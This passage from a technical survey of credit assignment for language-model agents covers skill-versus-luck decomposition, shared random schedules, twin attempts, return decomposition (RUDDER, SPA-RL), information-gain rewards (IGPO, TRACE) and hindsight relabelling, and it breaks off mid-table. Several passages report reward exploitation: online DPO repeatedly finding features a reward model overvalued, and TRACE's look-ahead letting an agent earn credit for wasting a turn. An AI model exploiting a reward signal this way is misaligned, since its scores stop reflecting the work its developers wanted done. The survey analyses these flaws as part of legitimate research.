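Because credit depends on the policy, stored pairs become outdated as the agent changes. A pair may train the agent to avoid an edit it no longer makes. The usual remedy is to collect new pairs after each round. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) does this for reasoning steps and discards pairs with a small margin. But new attempts at the same tasks may not be enough. Song and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both attribute their later declines in performance to overfitting to a limited training set.

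Tree search is harder on real websites because returning to an earlier page doesn't undo actions such as making a reservation. Putta and colleagues warn that their search could make many mistakes that are hard to reverse, especially with emails and payments. *What Broke & Why* (2026) avoids rewinding by looking for two separate attempts that reached the same page and then diverged. A checker's verdict on each action supplies the label, so the checker's errors can mislabel the pair.

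### When to train on stored pairs

In 2024, the instability of online reinforcement learning was a good reason to prefer offline training. Song and colleagues' PPO agent scored 22.1 on familiar ALFWorld chores, down from 60.0 before reinforcement learning, while ETO reached 68.6. That reason is weaker now that newer models with only 1.5 billion parameters score above 90 per cent after online training.

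Expense, time and danger are now better reasons to train on stored pairs. If each attempt uses paid searches, takes hours or changes real accounts, a trainer may have only a fixed collection of attempts. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent this way, using about 21,000 pairs of whole attempts to avoid the expense of online interaction. Stored pairs are also useful when a stronger model can supply better actions, since an agent that never tries the right action can't learn it from its own attempts.

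Offline data can also be safer when the judge is easy to exploit. In the text-generation experiments of *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a model on Danish tasks, while online DPO with the same reward model left it close to the baseline. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly finding features that the reward model overvalued. A fixed set of pairs still contains the judge's errors, but the agent can't discover new ones during training.

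## How can an agent's skill be told from luck?

At turn 2 of the bug-fixing example, the coding agent ran the failing test, and its chance of success rose from 0.30 to 0.60. The table gave the agent credit for the whole rise, but the test might have printed something less useful. Suppose that half the time it names the function at fault, which lifts the chance to 0.60, and half the time it hangs, which leaves the chance at 0.30. Running the test is then worth 0.45 on average, and the rise splits in two:

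0.60 − 0.30 = (0.45 − 0.30) + (0.60 − 0.45)

The first bracket, +0.15, is the advantage of running the test, and it is the same whatever the test prints. The second is the surprise in the environment's response, which is +0.15 if the test output includes the function's name and −0.15 if the test hangs. These surprises average zero, so they don't bias training, but they add noise because the same good decision receives a credit of +0.30 in one attempt and 0 in another.

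Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, extend this split to whole attempts. They treat the environment as a second player, called nature, whose moves are the replies. Nature's move has an advantage too, which is the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

The return of any attempt is then exactly

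G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

The three parts are the agent's average return, its skill and its luck. If the other four turns of the bug fix had predictable results, the final reward of 1 consists of 0.30 for the average, 0.55 for skill and 0.15 for luck. In a deterministic environment the luck term B is always zero, and every change in value counts as skill. Skill in this sense includes lucky guesses. If the agent opens a file at random and happens to pick the right one, the gain is part of that action's advantage.

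The formula can also be used to learn the three parts from old data. Pan and Schölkopf fit V, A and B together so that the two sides of the formula match on recorded attempts, while A averages zero over the agent's choices and B averages zero over nature's. They prove that if the data cover every possible transition, only the true values fit perfectly, whichever policy collected the data. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, the luck term B made no difference in the deterministic games. In the games with randomness, the full method beat a version without B, which beat a version with neither A nor B.

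The luck term is hard to learn because it requires averaging over every state that could have followed an action. Pan and Schölkopf trained a separate model of each game to approximate this average. For a language agent, such a model would have to predict the range of web pages or error messages that a command might return.

### Putting luck into the baseline

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use later events to identify luck, so they don't need to model the environment. In their example, Alice joins a soccer game with strangers and plays rather badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Before the game, their team seemed to have a 50 per cent chance of winning. With that chance as the baseline, the win gives each of Alice's actions a credit of +0.50. If Megan's ability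 made the chance 95 per cent, the credit should be only +0.05. The baseline can fairly include Megan's ability, even though Alice learned of it later, because nothing Alice did caused it.

In general, let Φ be some information taken from the rest of the attempt. The credit for an action is

Âₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φ)

Mesnard and colleagues prove that this gives the right gradient on average if Φ is independent of the action, given the state. The credit's mean square is also no larger than with the ordinary baseline V(sₜ). Venkatraman and colleagues' rule for critics with hidden information excludes later events from the same attempt, because the agent's action may have caused them. Counterfactual Credit Assignment tries to keep only the part of those events that the action didn't affect.

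Three networks do this. The first compresses the attempt into Φ, the second predicts the return from the state and Φ, and the third predicts the action from the same inputs. Training rewards the first network when Φ makes the return prediction more accurate and penalizes it when Φ makes the action easier to predict.

Counterfactual Credit Assignment learned quickly and consistently on a task where luck unrelated to the agent's choices had a large effect on the total reward. The agent can pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next, and then earn 1 for opening a door if it has the key. Every apple in an attempt is worth the same amount, either 1 or 10, chosen at random. The apples therefore bring in up to 10 or up to 100, which makes the door's reward hard to detect. An ordinary actor-critic method needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80 per cent of the time. When every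 apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task.

The main danger is that Φ still contains information about the action. In a simpler task with almost no noise, the method did worse than usual because it attributed part of the agent's own success to chance. Weakening the penalty made the results much worse.

Mesnard and colleagues also differ from Pan and Schölkopf in counting the agent's own later actions as luck when they judge an action. The repair at turn 4 is therefore good luck when judging the bad edit at turn 3.

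### The SkillLuck test

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, built a small test called SkillLuck to see whether a method can separate the two. The agent's first action takes it down one of two branches. On the skill branch, one choice at the last step earns 1 and the other earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides the reward whatever the agent does. An agent that acts at random succeeds half the time on either branch. Li and colleagues compare the credit in a skilful win with the credit in a lucky one and set two requirements:

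- the last action on the luck branch should get no credit
- the first action should get more credit for a skilful win than for a lucky one

The ordinary advantage meets only the requirement about the last action. Both branches are worth 0.50 to a random agent, so its first action has an advantage of zero whichever branch it takes. This is reasonable, since neither branch is better for an agent that hasn't learned what to do at the end. Once it has, the skill branch is worth 1. If the agent still chooses branches at random, its average is 0.75, so the skill branch has an advantage of +0.25.

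Hindsight methods, which score an action by how much more likely it becomes once the outcome is known, failed both requirements. A reward of 1 is equally likely on both branches, so knowing the reward leaves the probability of each first action at one half. Knowing the final state doesn't help either, because both branches end with the same observation. Li and colleagues add that these methods score each action in isolation, without accounting for the combined effect of the actions after it.

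One method replays a recorded attempt with some actions replaced by new ones sampled from the policy. It reuses the recorded random events wherever the state and action are unchanged. An action's credit is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. In this case, the Shapley value is the average fall in reward when the action is replaced, taken over the different sets of other actions that might also be replaced.

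Li and colleagues report that only this method meets both requirements, but a hand calculation for a simpler version with two decisions and a random agent gives a different result. In a skilful win, replacing only the first action lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.75. If the last action is replaced, the expected reward is 0.50 whether or not the first action is replaced too. The first action's credit is the average of these two reductions, 0.25 and 0, which is 0.125. In a lucky win, replacing the first action lowers the expected reward by 0.25 whether or not the last action is replaced, so its credit is 0.25. The last action correctly gets no credit in the lucky win, but the first action gets more credit than it does in the skilful win. The published ranking may depend on details that this simpler version leaves out.

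In training, the method was most useful when rewards were noisy. On a 100-step version without added noise, several older methods did as well or better. Li and colleagues then added random noise to the reward at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 per step and nearly 30 over the whole attempt. Their method succeeded more often than all the others in this test, because an attempt and its replay share the same noise, and subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. All the tests used tiny artificial environments, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

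### Giving a whole group the same luck

Simulation researchers have long used common random numbers, a technique that cancels out noise by exposing the options being compared to the same random events. For example, an analyst comparing two shop layouts can simulate both with the same stream of customers, so that a sudden rush doesn't make one layout look worse. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) applies this technique to the groups of attempts in GRPO, where one attempt may run into a broken tool that another doesn't.

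Sakib calls the random events that an attempt would meet its schedule. Some schedules are harder than others, and the luck share measures how much this matters for a given task and agent:

luck share = variance of the success rate across schedules / total variance of the reward

Suppose the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on half of the schedules and 20 per cent on the other half. Its success rate has a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.09 across schedules. The total variance of the reward is 0.25, so the luck share is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. The other 64 per cent includes the agent's random choices and whether it recovers from a particular fault, so it isn't pure skill.

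Sakib measured the luck share of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model in a simulated back office, where it changed orders, issued refunds and opened support tickets. Each eligible tool call had a 25 per cent chance of a fault. The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. An earlier version of the environment had a luck share of only 0.03, and Sakib redesigned it before the main study, so these figures don't show how much luck there is in real tasks.

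Errors by the grader can create differences where none exist. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are correct, and the grader independently marks each one as a failure with a probability of 10 per cent. The rewards differ unless the grader makes no mistakes or makes eight:

1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.57

So in 57 per cent of such groups, the grader scores equally good attempts differently. If it fails just one of the eight, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about −2.5 and each of the others +0.35.

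Sakib fixes this by giving every attempt in a group the same schedule and drawing a new one for the next group. The grader then fails either all the correct attempts in a group or none of them, so the false contrasts disappear. In training, 56 per cent of fully correct groups had a false contrast with separate schedules, and none did with shared ones.

Giving every attempt the same tool faults takes more care, because attempts make different calls in a different order. If a fault were tied to the fifth call, it might affect a refund in one attempt and a stock check in another. Sakib ties each fault to the tool, the record it acts on and the number of times the agent has tried that combination. The second lookup of a particular order then has the same fault in every attempt, however many other calls the agent has made.

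Sharing a schedule of tool faults doesn't change the odds that any single attempt faces. Sakib proves that sharing adds no bias when the baseline for an attempt is the average of the other attempts, but the proof doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation. One bad schedule can also ruin a whole group. When attempts shared tool faults, a little over half of the groups had identical rewards and so gave the agent nothing to learn from, compared with about 13 per cent when schedules were separate.

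### When shared luck makes the gradient noisier

If the luck share is above zero, sharing a schedule always reduces the noise in the difference between two rewards. But it can make the gradient noisier, as Sakib shows with a one-decision task. The agent answers correctly half the time, each group has eight attempts, and the grader fails 10 per cent of correct answers. Sharing the grader's errors lowers the variance of a reward difference from 0.495 to 0.450 but raises the variance of the gradient from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

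A shared error sets every reward in the group to zero, so the whole group's gradient disappears. Independent errors usually remove one or two rewards and leave the rest. In this task all the correct attempts push the model in the same direction, so losing one matters little and losing them all matters a lot. Sakib derives the exact condition for this kind of grading error. Sharing reduces the variance of the gradient, before any division by the standard deviation, only if

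E‖g‖² < (1/G²) E[Σᵢ rᵢ ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖²]

Here g is the group's gradient without grading errors, G is the number of attempts and rᵢ is the true reward of attempt i. Sᵢ is the direction that makes attempt i more likely, and S̄ is the average of these directions over the group. The right side is large when successful attempts would push the model in different directions. In the one-decision task, the left side is 0.050 and the right side is 0.014, so sharing hurts.

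The condition held for the back-office agent at all eight checkpoints Sakib tested. Sharing cut the gradient's variance by 21 to 30 per cent under grading errors and by 40 to 63 per cent under tool faults.

The benefit for learning was less clear. After training with tool faults, agents with shared schedules succeeded on 66.8 per cent of test tasks with faults, and those with separate schedules on 61.8 per cent. The three pairs of runs showed gains of 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points, an average of 5.1 when calculated from unrounded rates. But Sakib had registered a different criterion in advance, which required success averaged over the course of training to improve by at least 3 points, with a gain in every pair.

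Under tool faults the average gain was 3.7 points, but one pair showed a loss of 0.2, so the result missed the criterion. In that pair's shared run, one of the two in which Sakib measured the gradient, the gradient's variance had fallen substantially. Under grading errors the average gain was only 0.3 points, which also missed the criterion. Repeating one of those runs on different hardware changed its score by 5 points, so three pairs of runs are too few to tell whether sharing speeds up learning.

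### Twin attempts

Sakib keeps the environment's randomness the same across runs and leaves the agent's choices random. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search a fixed set of documents. Its method, TWICE, is a form of branching in which the continuations share the randomness in the agent's own choices, whereas in ordinary branching they make their random choices separately.

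Suppose the agent's search query gives it a 55 per cent chance of answering correctly, and an alternative query gives it 45 per cent. If the two outcomes are drawn independently, the worse query wins 20 per cent of comparisons (0.45 × 0.45), the better query wins 30 per cent, and the rest are ties. If instead one random number between 0 and 1 decides both outcomes, the first query succeeds when the number is below 0.55 and the second when it is below 0.45. The results then differ only 10 per cent of the time, always in favour of the better query. The average difference is 0.10 in both cases.

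TWICE gets close to this by controlling how the model picks its words. A language model can sample a token by adding random noise to the score of every possible token and taking the highest total. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. The noise can be stored and used again:

1. The agent makes an ordinary attempt, with the noise for each token labelled by turn, line and position in the line.
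2. At a chosen turn, the agent writes an alternative response with fresh noise.
3. The agent continues from that response, using the original noise in all later turns.
4. The trainer subtracts the reward of this twin from the reward of the original attempt.

The labels keep the two attempts aligned, so the next turn starts with the same noise in both, even if the alternative response is ten words longer.

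The estimate is unbiased because each twin, taken alone, is an ordinary sample from the policy. The original attempt's average reward from that turn on is Q(s, a), the twin's is V(s), and the difference between them is the advantage. This holds even if the noise lines up badly. Sharing it affects only the variance:

variance with shared noise = (1 − ρ) × variance with separate noise

Here ρ measures how closely the rewards of the two attempts move together, and it averaged 0.57. Surio and colleagues also prove that the number of pairs needed to find the sign of an advantage Δ grows as 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ², as long as the worse action rarely wins. For an advantage of 0.05, that is 20 pairs instead of 400, ignoring constant factors.

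A direct test of the credit used 1,036 decisions made by a 3-billion-parameter agent. The true advantage of each decision was estimated from 128 continuations. The table covers decisions whose estimated advantage was at least 0.05 above or below zero.

| Method | Credit with the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.8% |
| Tree search, comparing branches | 24.9% |
| Branching with separate luck | 21.7% |
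| VinePPO | 18.6% |
| TWICE | 6.9% |

Much of the improvement comes from ties, which count as neither right nor wrong. In training, 71 per cent of twin pairs in TWICE tied, 7 per cent had the wrong sign and 22 per cent had the right sign. For branching with separate luck, the figures were 48, 22 and 30 per cent. Among pairs that didn't tie, about three quarters had the right sign with TWICE, compared with 58 per cent with separate luck. The reference values are also uncertain, because an average of 128 results can have a standard error of more than four percentage points. Some of the smallest reference advantages may therefore have the wrong sign.

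Across seven question-answering benchmarks, TWICE raised the 3-billion-parameter agent's average score from 37.4 per cent with GRPO to 42.7, and a 7-billion-parameter agent's from 42.0 to 46.5. TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but giving GRPO twice as many attempts raised the smaller agent's score only to 38.1. With separate noise and everything else unchanged, the smaller agent scored 41.2 with TWICE, so the shared noise accounts for 1.5 points of its gain.

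TWICE works best with deterministic tools, which return the same result for the same request. Many simulators and sandboxed programs are deterministic, and a live website can be treated as such if the trainer saves its responses. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30 per cent of the retrieved passages, ρ fell from 0.57 to 0.36, and TWICE's lead over branching with separate luck shrank from 2.4 points to 1.7. The agents in the main experiments made at most four searches. Twins diverge over long continuations, so TWICE may help much less in attempts of a hundred turns.

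### What a log can show

A trainer with only a log of past attempts can't create twins or share schedules. According to Zhang, a trainer that can restore the full state before an action can run both the action and an alternative from that state, with the same policy, time limit, grader and rules for randomness afterwards. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect compared with that alternative. A different alternative or a different policy afterwards would give a different and equally valid answer. Since no restoration is perfect, Zhang recommends repeating branches that should be identical to see how much they vary.

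Without restoration, a log may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which a server can illustrate. An agent can restart the server or leave it alone. Half the time the server has frozen, and the agent can see this in a screenshot, but the log stores only text. The agent restarts frozen servers, leaves healthy ones alone and always succeeds. Here are two possible worlds:

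| Server | What the agent did | World 1: restart | World 1: leave alone | World 2: restart | World 2: leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Restarted it | Success | Failure | Success | Success |
| Healthy | Left it alone | Success | Success | Failure | Success |

In World 1, restarting is harmless and sometimes necessary, so its average effect compared with leaving the server alone is +1/2. In World 2, a frozen server recovers by itself and restarting a healthy one ruins the task, so the average effect is −1/2. The agent produces the same log in both worlds, with equal numbers of successful restarts and successful attempts without a restart, so more data of the same kind would never show which world the agent is in.

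Zhang gives two conditions under which a log is enough. Among attempts with the same recorded state, the agent's choice must be unrelated to how well each option would have turned out, and each option must have had some chance of being chosen. A language agent's log can meet the first condition if it is complete, including any screenshots, because the model's probabilities depend only on its input. But it is hard to find two attempts with the same complete history and different actions. Exact matches are rare even over the last few turns, as He and colleagues found.

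## How can a final reward be divided among earlier steps?

A log of finished attempts shows how each attempt went and how it ended, though it may not show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This is enough to train a model to predict the final reward from the first few turns of an attempt. Return decomposition uses such a model to divide the reward, giving each turn the change in the prediction when that turn is added to the input. If the prediction for the bug-fixing agent rises from 0.30 to 0.60 when turn 2, the failing test, is added, that turn receives 0.30.

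Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, introduced this approach. Their shares look like a critic's temporal-difference errors, but they play a different role. In RUDDER the shares replace the original reward, so the agent learns as if the environment had paid it a little at each step:

1. Store complete attempts, and train more often on those whose reward the model predicted badly.
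2. Train an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, to predict the final reward at every step.
3. Give each step the difference between consecutive predictions.
4. At the end, add a correction equal to the actual reward minus the sum of the shares.

The model must not learn to predict the reward from the last state alone. The repaired file is enough to show that the coding agent succeeded, so the model could predict the reward without using the turns that repaired the file. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away", and to prevent it they give the model the changes between consecutive steps.

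### What RUDDER's theorem guarantees

RUDDER keeps the same optimal policies as the original task. If R is the actual reward and hₜ is the share for step t, the correction makes the total come out right in every attempt:

Σₜ hₜ + (R − Σₜ hₜ) = R

Suppose a failed attempt looked promising and its shares add up to 0.80. The correction is then −0.80, which brings the total to 0. Since no attempt's total changes, every policy has the same expected reward as before, and the best policies stay the same.

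The theorem assumes no discounting, because with a discount, moving part of the reward to an earlier turn would raise the total. It also assumes that the agent learns from the sum of the shares. If each turn is trained only on its own share, a wrong share can reinforce the wrong behaviour even when the total is right.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the shares being sensible. Dividing the reward equally among all the turns also keeps the same optimal policies. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that learning is easiest when the average share equals the change in action value:

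E[hₜ] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

With these shares, the expected reward after the current step is zero, whatever the agent does. The average share for an action then equals its Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the agent can compare actions without estimating future rewards. Like a critic, the model has to keep learning as the agent changes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that it is hard to prove that the whole process reaches an optimal policy.

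In one test of RUDDER, an agent in a grid world receives a large reward at the end if it defuses a bomb, but a small penalty for each move towards it. RUDDER learned the task faster than temporal-difference learning, ordinary averaging of returns and tree search at every delay tested, and its lead grew with the delay. Across 52 Atari games, RUDDER finished with a higher score than PPO in 29 and a lower one in 23. It helped most in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where it moved reward to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences and that RUDDER may assign spurious rewards to some steps.

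### Training the shares to add up

Later methods skip the predictions for partial attempts. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that learns a reward for each step directly, by making the sum match the final reward. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, use the same kind of objective for language agents. Their agent first imitates expert attempts, then makes ten attempts of its own at each training task. A second language model reads the history at each step and outputs a contribution, cₜ. Training minimizes

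loss = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T − R)²

The agent then trains with PPO on a new reward at each step:

reward = cₜ + 0.5 × gₜ

where gₜ is 1 if the environment could carry out the action and 0 otherwise. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld chores was:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| PPO, final reward only | 73.9% |
| SPA-RL without the contributions | 77.6% |
| SPA-RL without the bonus for executable actions | 77.6% |
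| Full SPA-RL | 79.1% |

The best competing methods reached 75.4 per cent. Adding the contributions to the executability bonus gained only 1.5 points, or two of the test's 134 tasks. SPA-RL beat the closest competitor by 1.1 points on WebShop and by 1.3 on VirtualHome, another set of simulated household tasks. In a separate comparison on ALFWorld, dividing the final reward equally among the steps did no better than PPO, so the learned shares seem to carry some information.

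However, a correct total doesn't determine each step's share. If two actions appear together in every successful attempt and in no failed one, contributions of 0.9 and 0.1 fit the data as well as 0.1 and 0.9. Separating their contributions requires data from attempts that include only one of the actions.

SPA-RL also lacks RUDDER's guarantee. Its contributions add up only approximately to the final reward, and it doesn't correct for the difference. Its bonus for executable actions changes the total reward more. Twenty executable actions earn 10 in bonuses before discounting, while the contributions add up to about 1, so the combined reward can favour a long attempt over a short successful one.

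### Measuring progress towards a known answer

In question answering, the trainer usually knows the correct answer, so it can measure progress by checking how likely a language model is to give that answer after each turn. This doesn't require training a predictor.

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent itself to score each turn. After each turn, the method, IGPO, appends the correct answer to the transcript and computes the average log-probability the agent assigns to the answer's tokens. The turn's information gain is the increase in this average since the previous turn. The agent doesn't generate any extra text, and the calculation adds less than 0.02 per cent to the time for a training step.

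IGPO takes each turn's gain, subtracts the mean for a group of 16 attempts and divides by the standard deviation. It then credits each turn with the sum of the results from that turn onwards. This sum includes a separate score for the final answer, based on its word overlap with the correct one. Gains can differ even when all 16 attempts fail, so the agent can learn from groups that would provide no training signal under GRPO.

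These are the average scores for word overlap across seven question-answering datasets:

| Training signal | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The combination did far better than either signal alone, especially with the smaller model, which more often produced groups with identical rewards.

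IGPO can also penalize good research. One training question asked who wrote *Childhood*, without saying which work it meant. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book of that name, but the dataset listed someone else, so the turn received a gain of −0.81. Wang and colleagues found many such ambiguous questions in the training data and consider them the main reason IGPO did worse than GRPO on about 3.6 per cent of test questions.

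*CIGPO* (2026), which also rewards information gain, compares the total gain in 3,972 attempts. The total averaged 4.06 in correct attempts and 2.10 in attempts that gave a wrong answer in the right format. As the paper notes, this difference doesn't show that higher gains caused the successes, because easier questions could produce both.

A model other than the agent can measure progress. *TIPS* (Xie et al.) uses the likelihood that a separate teacher model assigns to the correct answer as a potential. This is a form of reward shaping with its own theorem about preserving optimal policies. Xie et al. report an 11.8 per cent improvement over PPO in exact-match score with a 7-billion-parameter model.

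### Two turns through TRACE

Tao and colleagues measure progress with a frozen copy of the model from before training. IGPO's measure changes whenever the agent does, but theirs stays fixed. They also use a different scale. If ℓₖ is the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens after k turns, the remaining gap is

dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1

The 0.1 keeps the gap above zero. The value of the state and the credit for the next turn are then

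V(sₖ) = log(d₀ / dₖ)

δₖ = V(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ) = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Suppose an agent searches for a company's founder and then opens a biography:

| Point in the attempt | Average log-probability | Remaining gap | Value | Credit for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3.9 | 4.0 | 0 | |
| After the search | −1.9 | 2.0 | 0.69 | log(4.0 / 2.0) = 0.69 |
| After opening the page | −0.4 | 0.5 | 2.08 | log(2.0 / 0.5) = 1.39 |

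The search raised the log-probability by 2.0, and the page raised it by 1.5. TRACE still gives the page more credit because the page closed three quarters of the gap left after the search, while the search closed only half of the gap before it.

The two credits add up to log(4.0 / 0.5) = 2.08, which depends only on the first and last gaps. In general,

δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_{T−1} = V(s_T) − V(s₀)

A turn that leaves the gap unchanged therefore gets zero, so padding earns nothing. If a turn doubles the gap from 0.5 to 1.0, it gets −0.69, and returning the gap to 0.5 earns +0.69. In one real attempt, the agent had to find the venue of a boxing match. Opening a report that named the venue earned +5.86, and searching the same page again earned 0.00.

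IGPO's raw gains have the same endpoint property, but subtracting the group mean breaks it. With a standard deviation of 0.4, a turn that adds nothing gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5 if the mean gain is 0.2, and +0.5 if the mean is −0.2.

### Why TRACE looks several turns ahead

A search may return only a list of links, and the useful evidence appears only when the agent opens one of them. The search then gets little credit even though the next turn depended on it. To correct this, TRACE replaces each turn's credit with a weighted average of the credit for that turn and the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Near the end of an attempt, it averages over the turns that remain.

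This gives up the endpoint property. In the two-turn example, the search now gets (0.69 + 0.8 × 1.39) / 1.8 = 1.00 and the page still gets 1.39, for a total of 2.39 instead of 2.08. Now insert an empty turn before the search. Its own credit is zero, but its average is

(0 + 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.64 × 1.39) / 2.44 = 0.59

The total rises to 2.98, so an agent can earn credit for wasting a turn just before a useful one. TRACE also departs from the exact sum by adding part of the outcome credit to the last three turns. Tao and colleagues accept both departures so that credit can reach earlier turns and stay tied to the final result.

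In training, each turn's credit has a weight of only 0.2, and the ordinary GRPO advantage has a weight of 1. The agents trained on synthetic questions that required at least two documents, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. These are their scores on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| GSPO, a variant that weights whole responses | 29.7 | 39.7 |
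| GiGPO | 27.7 | 33.0 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 |

TRACE raises scores from 7.2 to 35.6 and from 8.4 to 42.6, but GRPO achieves about four fifths of each gain. Turn-level credit accounts for the remaining 5.6 and 6.2 points. With the larger model, TRACE leads GSPO by only 2.9 points. TRACE also beat GRPO on three benchmarks that use the open web.

In further tests with the smaller model, the log-ratio scored 35.5. Replacing it with the raw change in log-probability, which is closer to IGPO's measure, lowered the score to 32.4, while dividing that change by the remaining gap gave 34.6. Looking too many turns ahead lowered the score to 28.9, below GRPO's, and giving turn-level credit too much weight lowered it to 31.1. Each result comes from a single training run, so the gap of about one point between the two best formulas could be noise.

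TRACE needs a short answer that is known in advance. Tao and colleagues doubt that the log-probability of a reference solution would be reliable for tasks such as multi-file code changes, and suggest using signals from running the code instead.

### A correct total can hide wrong shares

As with a critic, a wrong intermediate value moves credit between turns without changing the total. If the middle gap in the two-turn example were 1.0 instead of 2.0, the two turns would swap credits.

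Also, the model estimates how easily the agent could answer now, whereas the true value is the agent's chance of success given what it is likely to do next. Suppose an agent has found a founder's name but not the birthplace it needs, and would have a 20 per cent chance of answering correctly now. If it searches again, it finds the birthplace 90 per cent of the time and then answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise its chance stays at 20 per cent. The true value is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The model's estimate gives the first search too little credit because it ignores the later searches that the first one makes possible.

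The measure can also drop at the wrong turn. One of Tao and colleagues' agents had to count how many of three women shared a surname. It searched an incomplete web page for "Bush", found no match and concluded that none of them had that name. The search received −4.05, but it was a reasonable check, and the mistake was treating the missing name as proof. Zhang therefore distinguishes information gain from causal contribution, and treats a model's score as only a proxy until someone checks it against real continuations.

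### Sharing credit between turns that need each other

When two turns are useful only together, a running prediction usually gives most of the credit to the second one. Shapley values remove this dependence on order. A turn's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the chance of success, averaged over every order in which the turns could have been added.

Suppose one document names a company's founder and another lists the birthplaces of ten founders. The agent's chances of giving the right birthplace are:

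| Documents read | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Name only | 0.20 |
| Birthplaces only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.90 |

There are two possible orders:

| Order | Credit for the name | Credit for the birthplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Birthplaces first | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the agent read the name first, changes in the prediction would give that turn only 0.20. The Shapley values still add up to 0.90, but they reflect that the list was of little use without the name.

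With two turns, the trainer needs four success rates. With 20 turns there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and estimating the success rate of each from eight runs would take more than eight million runs to assess a single attempt. Sampling 50 random orders of the turns would still take nearly 8,000 runs.

The trainer must also decide what to put in place of a turn that is left out. If the agent ran a search and then opened the third result, removing the search leaves nothing to open. The trainer could replace the search with an empty turn, a stronger model's choice, or a new action from the policy, as in the SkillLuck test. These replacements would give different success rates and therefore different shares of the same reward.

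## What can be learned by looking back at a finished attempt?

Once an attempt is over, the trainer knows what it achieved, which the agent didn't know at any turn. Relabelling uses this knowledge to change the goal. If an agent failed to find one product but found another, its attempt becomes a successful example of finding the second product. Hindsight credit keeps the original goal and measures how much more likely an action looks once we know how the attempt ended.

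### Turning a failure into a success at something else

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a relabelling method, HER, and tested it mainly on robot arms. In the paper's example, a hockey player's shot passes to the right of the net. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it.

In HER, the policy receives a goal as well as a state. After each attempt, the trainer stores every action with its original goal and reward. It then picks a goal that the attempt reached, such as its final state, and stores the actions again with that goal and new rewards.

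In one test, an agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 for every move until the strings matched. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an untrained agent almost never succeeds. A standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits, or up to 50 bits with hindsight experience replay (HER).

HER relies on three conditions:

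- The goal affects what the agent does, but not how the environment responds.
- The trainer can tell which goal a given state satisfies.
- The learning algorithm can use actions that the agent chose while pursuing a different goal.

PPO and GRPO need a correction to meet the last condition, because they learn from the current policy's own actions, and the policy would act differently under a new goal. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) derives policy-gradient estimators for this case.

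### Rewriting the instruction

A language agent's goal is a sentence, so giving a finished attempt a new goal means writing a new sentence. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses a language model to do this. Suppose an agent compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. It has failed the task, but its comparison is complete and correct. The model discards attempts with serious errors. For each remaining attempt, it lists what the agent achieved and writes a request that those results would satisfy, without changing the recorded attempt. A model from another developer then checks whether the attempt satisfies the new request.

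Ding relabelled 3,000 failed attempts on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and kept 71.5 per cent of them. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 unseen tasks:

| Training | Success | New goals that human reviewers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 17.8% | none used |
| AgentHER with random goals | 20.4% | not measured |
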